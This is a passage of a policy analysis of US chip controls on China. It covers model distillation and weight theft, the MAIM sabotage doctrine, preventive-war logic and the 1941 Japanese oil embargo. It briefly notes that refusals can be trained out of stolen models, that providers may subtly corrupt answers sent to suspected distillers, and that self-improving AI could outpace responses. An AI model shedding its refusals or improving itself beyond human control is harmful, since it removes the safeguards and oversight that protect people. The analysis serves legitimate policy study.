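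Models released in spring 2027 will have had much of their training before companies lost any chips, so the first informative releases are likely to come in the second half of the year. Companies might also rush out a model before February to use computing power they expect to lose, which would look like carelessness caused by a wider gap when it was a response to the deadline.

The theory that recklessness peaks at a middling gap is the hardest to test, because its supporters can explain either result afterwards by moving China to the other side of the peak. They need to say in advance where they think China is. Those who think it is already in the dangerous range should expect Chinese developers to become more careful if the gap grows well beyond a year, while those who think it is still almost level should expect them to become less careful first.

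## Stealing models, sabotage and attack

A Chinese developer that loses its rented chips could skip every safety test and still be short of computing power. A state in that position may try to close the gap without relying on its own research. It can steal the leader's models, sabotage its projects or, in the extreme case, go to war before the leader becomes too strong.

### Two ways to take a model

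Distillation requires only access to the stronger model. Developers send it thousands of questions, keep the best answers and train their own model to give similar ones. Their model learns the skills the questions covered, but not everything the stronger model can do. A thief who copies the weights gets the model itself. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

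| | Distillation | Theft of weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the laggard gets | Some of the model's skills | The whole model |
| Compute it still needs | Enough to train and run its own model | Enough to run the stolen one |
| How it happens | Continuously, through ordinary accounts | In a single break-in |
| What the leader can do | Close accounts, or limit or alter the answers | Almost nothing once the file has gone |
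| Legal position | Not illegal in itself, but can breach the provider's terms | A crime |

Distillation can work with little data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from Alibaba. They warned that relying too heavily on the method would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, includes their project.

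### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024. They allegedly got around American restrictions by buying access through grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations". The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, which does not mean that the government ordered it.

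Some details of the accusation don't fit together. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, and both American models came out after July 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. The agencies also write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, so the data could have affected only the last stage of training.

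DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 15 billion tokens distilled from another model would be about a thousandth of the total. They still matter because developers use such data late in training, when a few thousand good examples can teach a model to reason or write code better.

When US Commerce Department officials raised distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called it a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. They have a point about distillation, since developers elsewhere distil models too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models, although these are open models that Chinese developers chose to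 publish.

People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Going by figures that Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic gave in July, distillation has halved the US lead, shortening it by six to nine months. This is probably a high estimate, because Anthropic sells models that are being distilled and wants tighter controls. Seth also reports Chhabra saying that Anthropic was closing accounts linked to distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week", which suggests that blocking it is difficult.

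### Whether a chip shortage makes theft more likely

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to a company with too few chips because an American model answers a hard question once, at the American company's data centre, and the Chinese team can then use the answer repeatedly in training. If this is right, tighter chip controls make each distilled answer more valuable.

The chip controls have probably encouraged distillation, but Chinese developers would probably do it without them, because it saves money and time even for companies with plenty of chips. There is no useful earlier period to compare, because the controls began less than two months before ChatGPT came out.

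A stolen model is less useful to a country that can't run many copies of it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that China's shortage of compute might keep it from competing even if it had the same models. Chip controls therefore limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, but they also widen the capability gap, which makes the stolen model a bigger improvement over the thief's own.

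Theft also limits what chip controls can achieve. Under the square-root pattern described earlier, a lab with 3.5 times its rival's compute gets about 5.6 months ahead in a year, and one with seven times the compute gets about 7.5 months ahead. If Chinese spies stole the best American model once a year, the gap would fall to zero each time and grow again, averaging about 2.8 months in the first case and 3.7 in the second. Doubling the compute advantage would then add less than a month to the average gap. Better protection for the weights would gain more time than tighter chip controls, if it were feasible.

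### When a stolen model restores the hope of winning

In models where danger peaks at a middling gap, a state too far behind to gain enough from rushing is fairly safe. Stealing a model can suddenly narrow the gap and make that state dangerous again. In the worked example for these models, with enmity at 0.8, the state far behind waits because rushing would raise its chance of winning by only two percentage points, and it needs 2.5 to make rushing worthwhile. If a stolen model raises the gain to ten points, it rushes.

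The thief would also understand the model less well than its makers. If that raises the risk of disaster from the example's 10% to 40%, rushing has to add ten points to be worthwhile, and the same laggard would be close to indifferent. A thief that recognized the danger would therefore be less inclined to rush, but a government that had just stolen a model that worked well in American hands might easily underestimate the risk.

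A stolen model would come without some of its original safeguards. American developers screen requests with filters and watch accounts for suspicious behaviour, but these systems run on the developers' own servers. The model itself would still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have removed refusals from open models with fairly little extra training. A distilled model may also lack refusals if its developers leave them out of the answers they train it on.

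One American countermeasure could make this worse. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make distillation less useful. A Chinese developer that didn't notice would build a less reliable model and might not know where it was unreliable. That slows China's progress but makes its AI somewhat less safe, which isn't worth it if other countries share the risk.

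### Threatening the leader's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If only one state had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and its rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use them. The rivals would therefore disrupt the project before it succeeded, and the leader, expecting this, would hold back.

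The rivals could start by spying, which might include stealing the weights. They might then secretly tamper with training, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet, and finally fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that all this is feasible today. Data centres are large and give off a lot of heat, which makes them hard to put underground, and security at most AI companies is lax.

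MAIM depends on sabotaging a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. The saboteur doesn't have to survive a first strike or admit responsibility. On this theory, threats from the state that is behind are useful because they give the leader a reason for caution that competition between American companies doesn't.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses it, and so does a state that carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1 to the leader and sabotage fails 20% of the time. Carrying on is then the better choice unless sabotage also does more than 0.25 of damage beyond the loss of the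 project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the leader would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify harsher measures. This answers the objection only if the state threatening sabotage is willing to take those measures.

The saboteur also has to act in time. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that MAIM assumes rivals can detect dangerous progress and stop it. If AI systems could improve themselves to superintelligence in days or weeks, no one would have time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take months to years. A state could also hit the wrong target. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a government that mistakenly believes a rival is training its most advanced model in a particular data centre,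 perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. They also expect sabotage to slow AI development without stopping it for good.

Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that Washington will back down. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three steps of the argument hold.

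| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| China doesn't expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and Washington backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and Washington doesn't back down | 17% |

Delaney concludes that MAIM has about a 25% chance of working. The last row of the table describes two nuclear powers in open conflict over AI. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how chip controls could matter. If a wider gap raised the first figure in the table from 70% to 90%, the chance of that conflict would rise from 17% to about 22%.

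MAIM and the case for a large lead also imply opposite security policies. Anthropic wants American companies to protect their weights so that nobody can steal the lead. But Delaney notes that a laggard that can still steal the best models has less need to attack, because it never falls far behind. He adds that people who favour MAIM might want companies to stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals can watch the project and hack it instead of bombing it. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly think that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer war if they lose hope of stealing or disrupting a rival's models. Perfect security could thus protect the leader's months of slack from theft but also raise the chance of an attack.

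### Why a declining state might attack

War harms both sides, so they should usually prefer a deal. They may still fail to reach one when the balance of power is about to shift. The state that is losing power can fight now or accept a deal that its rival could break after growing stronger.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, of which 20 comes in the next few years and 80 later. A war now would give the declining state a 40% chance of winning everything and do it 10 worth of damage, so fighting is worth 30 to it. If its chance of winning a later war will be only 10%, fighting for the remaining 80 would gain it 8 on average and do it 10 worth of damage. It couldn't credibly threaten to fight then, so its rival would have no reason to give it any of the 80. The most its rival can offer is the first 20, which is less than the 30 the declining state expects from fighting now.

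| Chance of winning a war | Cost of war | Value of war now | Most a peaceful deal can offer | What the declining state does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% now, 10% later | 10 | 30 | 20 | Attacks |
| 40% now, 35% later | 10 | 30 | 38 | Makes a deal |
| 10% now, 10% later | 10 | 0 | 20 | Makes a deal |
| 40% now, 10% later | 50 | −10 | 20 | Makes a deal |

The state in the third row is the weakest of the four at first but doesn't attack, because it has nothing further to lose by waiting. The danger comes from a large expected *fall* in strength, so a sudden tightening of chip controls could be more dangerous than a wide gap that has lasted for years. In the fourth row, nuclear weapons make war so destructive that even a steep decline doesn't justify it.

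How much power a state expects to lose because of AI depends on what its leaders believe about the technology. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, analyses three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state to attack. It finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

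That would make the leader the more likely attacker. It also suggests controls that create an American monopoly could make Washington more willing to use force if China were about to catch up. The later version of the study, quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI, finds the odds of attack highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. American AI companies and officials have been making roughly that case in public. If Chinese leaders come to believe it too, they will have more reason to fear falling behind, whatever the real value of the lead.

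In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but neither country has nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, although they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be much more likely if the other side's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

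*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes reducing the danger by making the United States better able to withstand an opponent's AI, instead of trying to win the race or limit its pace. A country that could survive a rival's lead would have less reason to attack to prevent it, so Beijing would also be less dangerous if it took the same approach.

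### Japan and the oil embargo

Japan in 1941 fits the logic of preventive war closely. It had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. In late July 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps. Roosevelt seems to have meant to allow some oil sales, but American officials never released the money to pay for them, so the freeze became a complete embargo.

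On 31 July Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told Emperor Hirohito that Japan's oil would last two years, or 18 months if it went to war. Hirohito asked whether Japan could win a victory like the one over the Russian fleet in 1905. Nagano said he wasn't sure it could win at all.

Japan's leaders planned to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. On 5 November the government's Planning Board presented a forecast for a war with the United States. Japan had 8.4 million kilolitres of oil in stock, and the planners set aside 1.5 million of that as a reserve.

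| Million kilolitres | First year | Second year | Third year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Available at the start, above the reserve | 6.9 | 2.55 | 0.15 |
| From captured oilfields | 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Produced at home, including synthetic oil | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Used | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.75 |
| Left at the end | 2.55 | 0.15 | 0.7 |

After two years, Japan would have had about 11 days' oil left above the reserve. Without the captured oilfields, it would have run out after about 18 months, which matches Nagano's estimate.

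Japan also expected to fall further behind at sea. Its planners thought their fleet had about 70% of the American fleet's strength in late 1941, but that American shipbuilding would reduce this to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

Japan's odds were poor even so. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, told the prime minister in 1940 that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. In August 1941 a government institute simulated the war and concluded Japan would lose. The navy's leaders thought they could fight well for two years and declined to predict anything after that. Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October, feared that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing.

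Japan and the United States did bargain. On 20 November 1941 Japan offered to withdraw its troops from southern Indochina in return for oil. On 26 November the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, proposed that Japan leave Indochina and China altogether. If Japan had agreed, it would have lost its conquests there and still depended on American oil, which Washington could cut off again. Japan's leaders decided on war on 1 December and attacked six days later.

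Japan was already aggressive before the embargo. It had invaded China, and on 2 July its leaders had agreed to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. But the embargo gave them a deadline, and it made a war they expected to be very risky seem better than waiting. Most states under sanctions don't attack the country that imposed them, so this case is evidence only that a cut-off can lead to war.

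### Where oil and chips differ

Japan's position got worse every day after the oil embargo because its army and navy kept burning oil, whereas chips keep working for years. If Washington cuts off Chinese companies' rented computing power, they will train models more slowly, but China's navy will still be able to sail. China also has more ways to replace what it loses. Japan could produce only about a tenth of the oil it needed, while Rhodium estimates that China's chip industry could reduce the compute gap to 5x by 2030 even under strict controls.

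Japan could capture the oil it lacked, and the oilfields in the Dutch East Indies kept producing after it took them. TSMC's factories in Taiwan depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, and would probably stop making advanced chips soon after an invasion, so China would not get the chips it wants. But an invasion could cut off the supply of new chips to the United States, which would slow the growth of the compute gap. This gives Beijing a reason to threaten Taiwan, and the reason gets stronger as China's supply of American chips falls, because China would have less to lose if production stopped.

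Beijing also shows little sign of seeing the chip controls as a threat to its survival. In 1941 Japan was trying to buy all the oil it could, but in 2026 China has held back imports of H200 chips that Washington had approved. China and the United States also deter each other with nuclear weapons. Japan's leaders could hope that a quick victory would persuade the Americans to make peace, but nobody could expect a missile attack on an American data centre to do that.

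Nagano could calculate how long Japan's oil would last, but nobody knows when AI will become decisive, or whether it will. This uncertainty gives Chinese leaders a reason to wait, but it could disappear quickly if an American company announced that its AI was designing its own successors without human help. They would then have months or less to decide whether China's position was about to collapse.

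The embargo also shows how officials can make a policy harsher than a president intended. The number of licences BIS grants under the November rule will partly determine whether Chinese companies lose some of their rented compute or nearly all of it. Hull told Japan what it would have to do to get its oil back, but American officials justify the chip controls by what China might do with advanced AI, so it is hard to see what Beijing could offer to end them.
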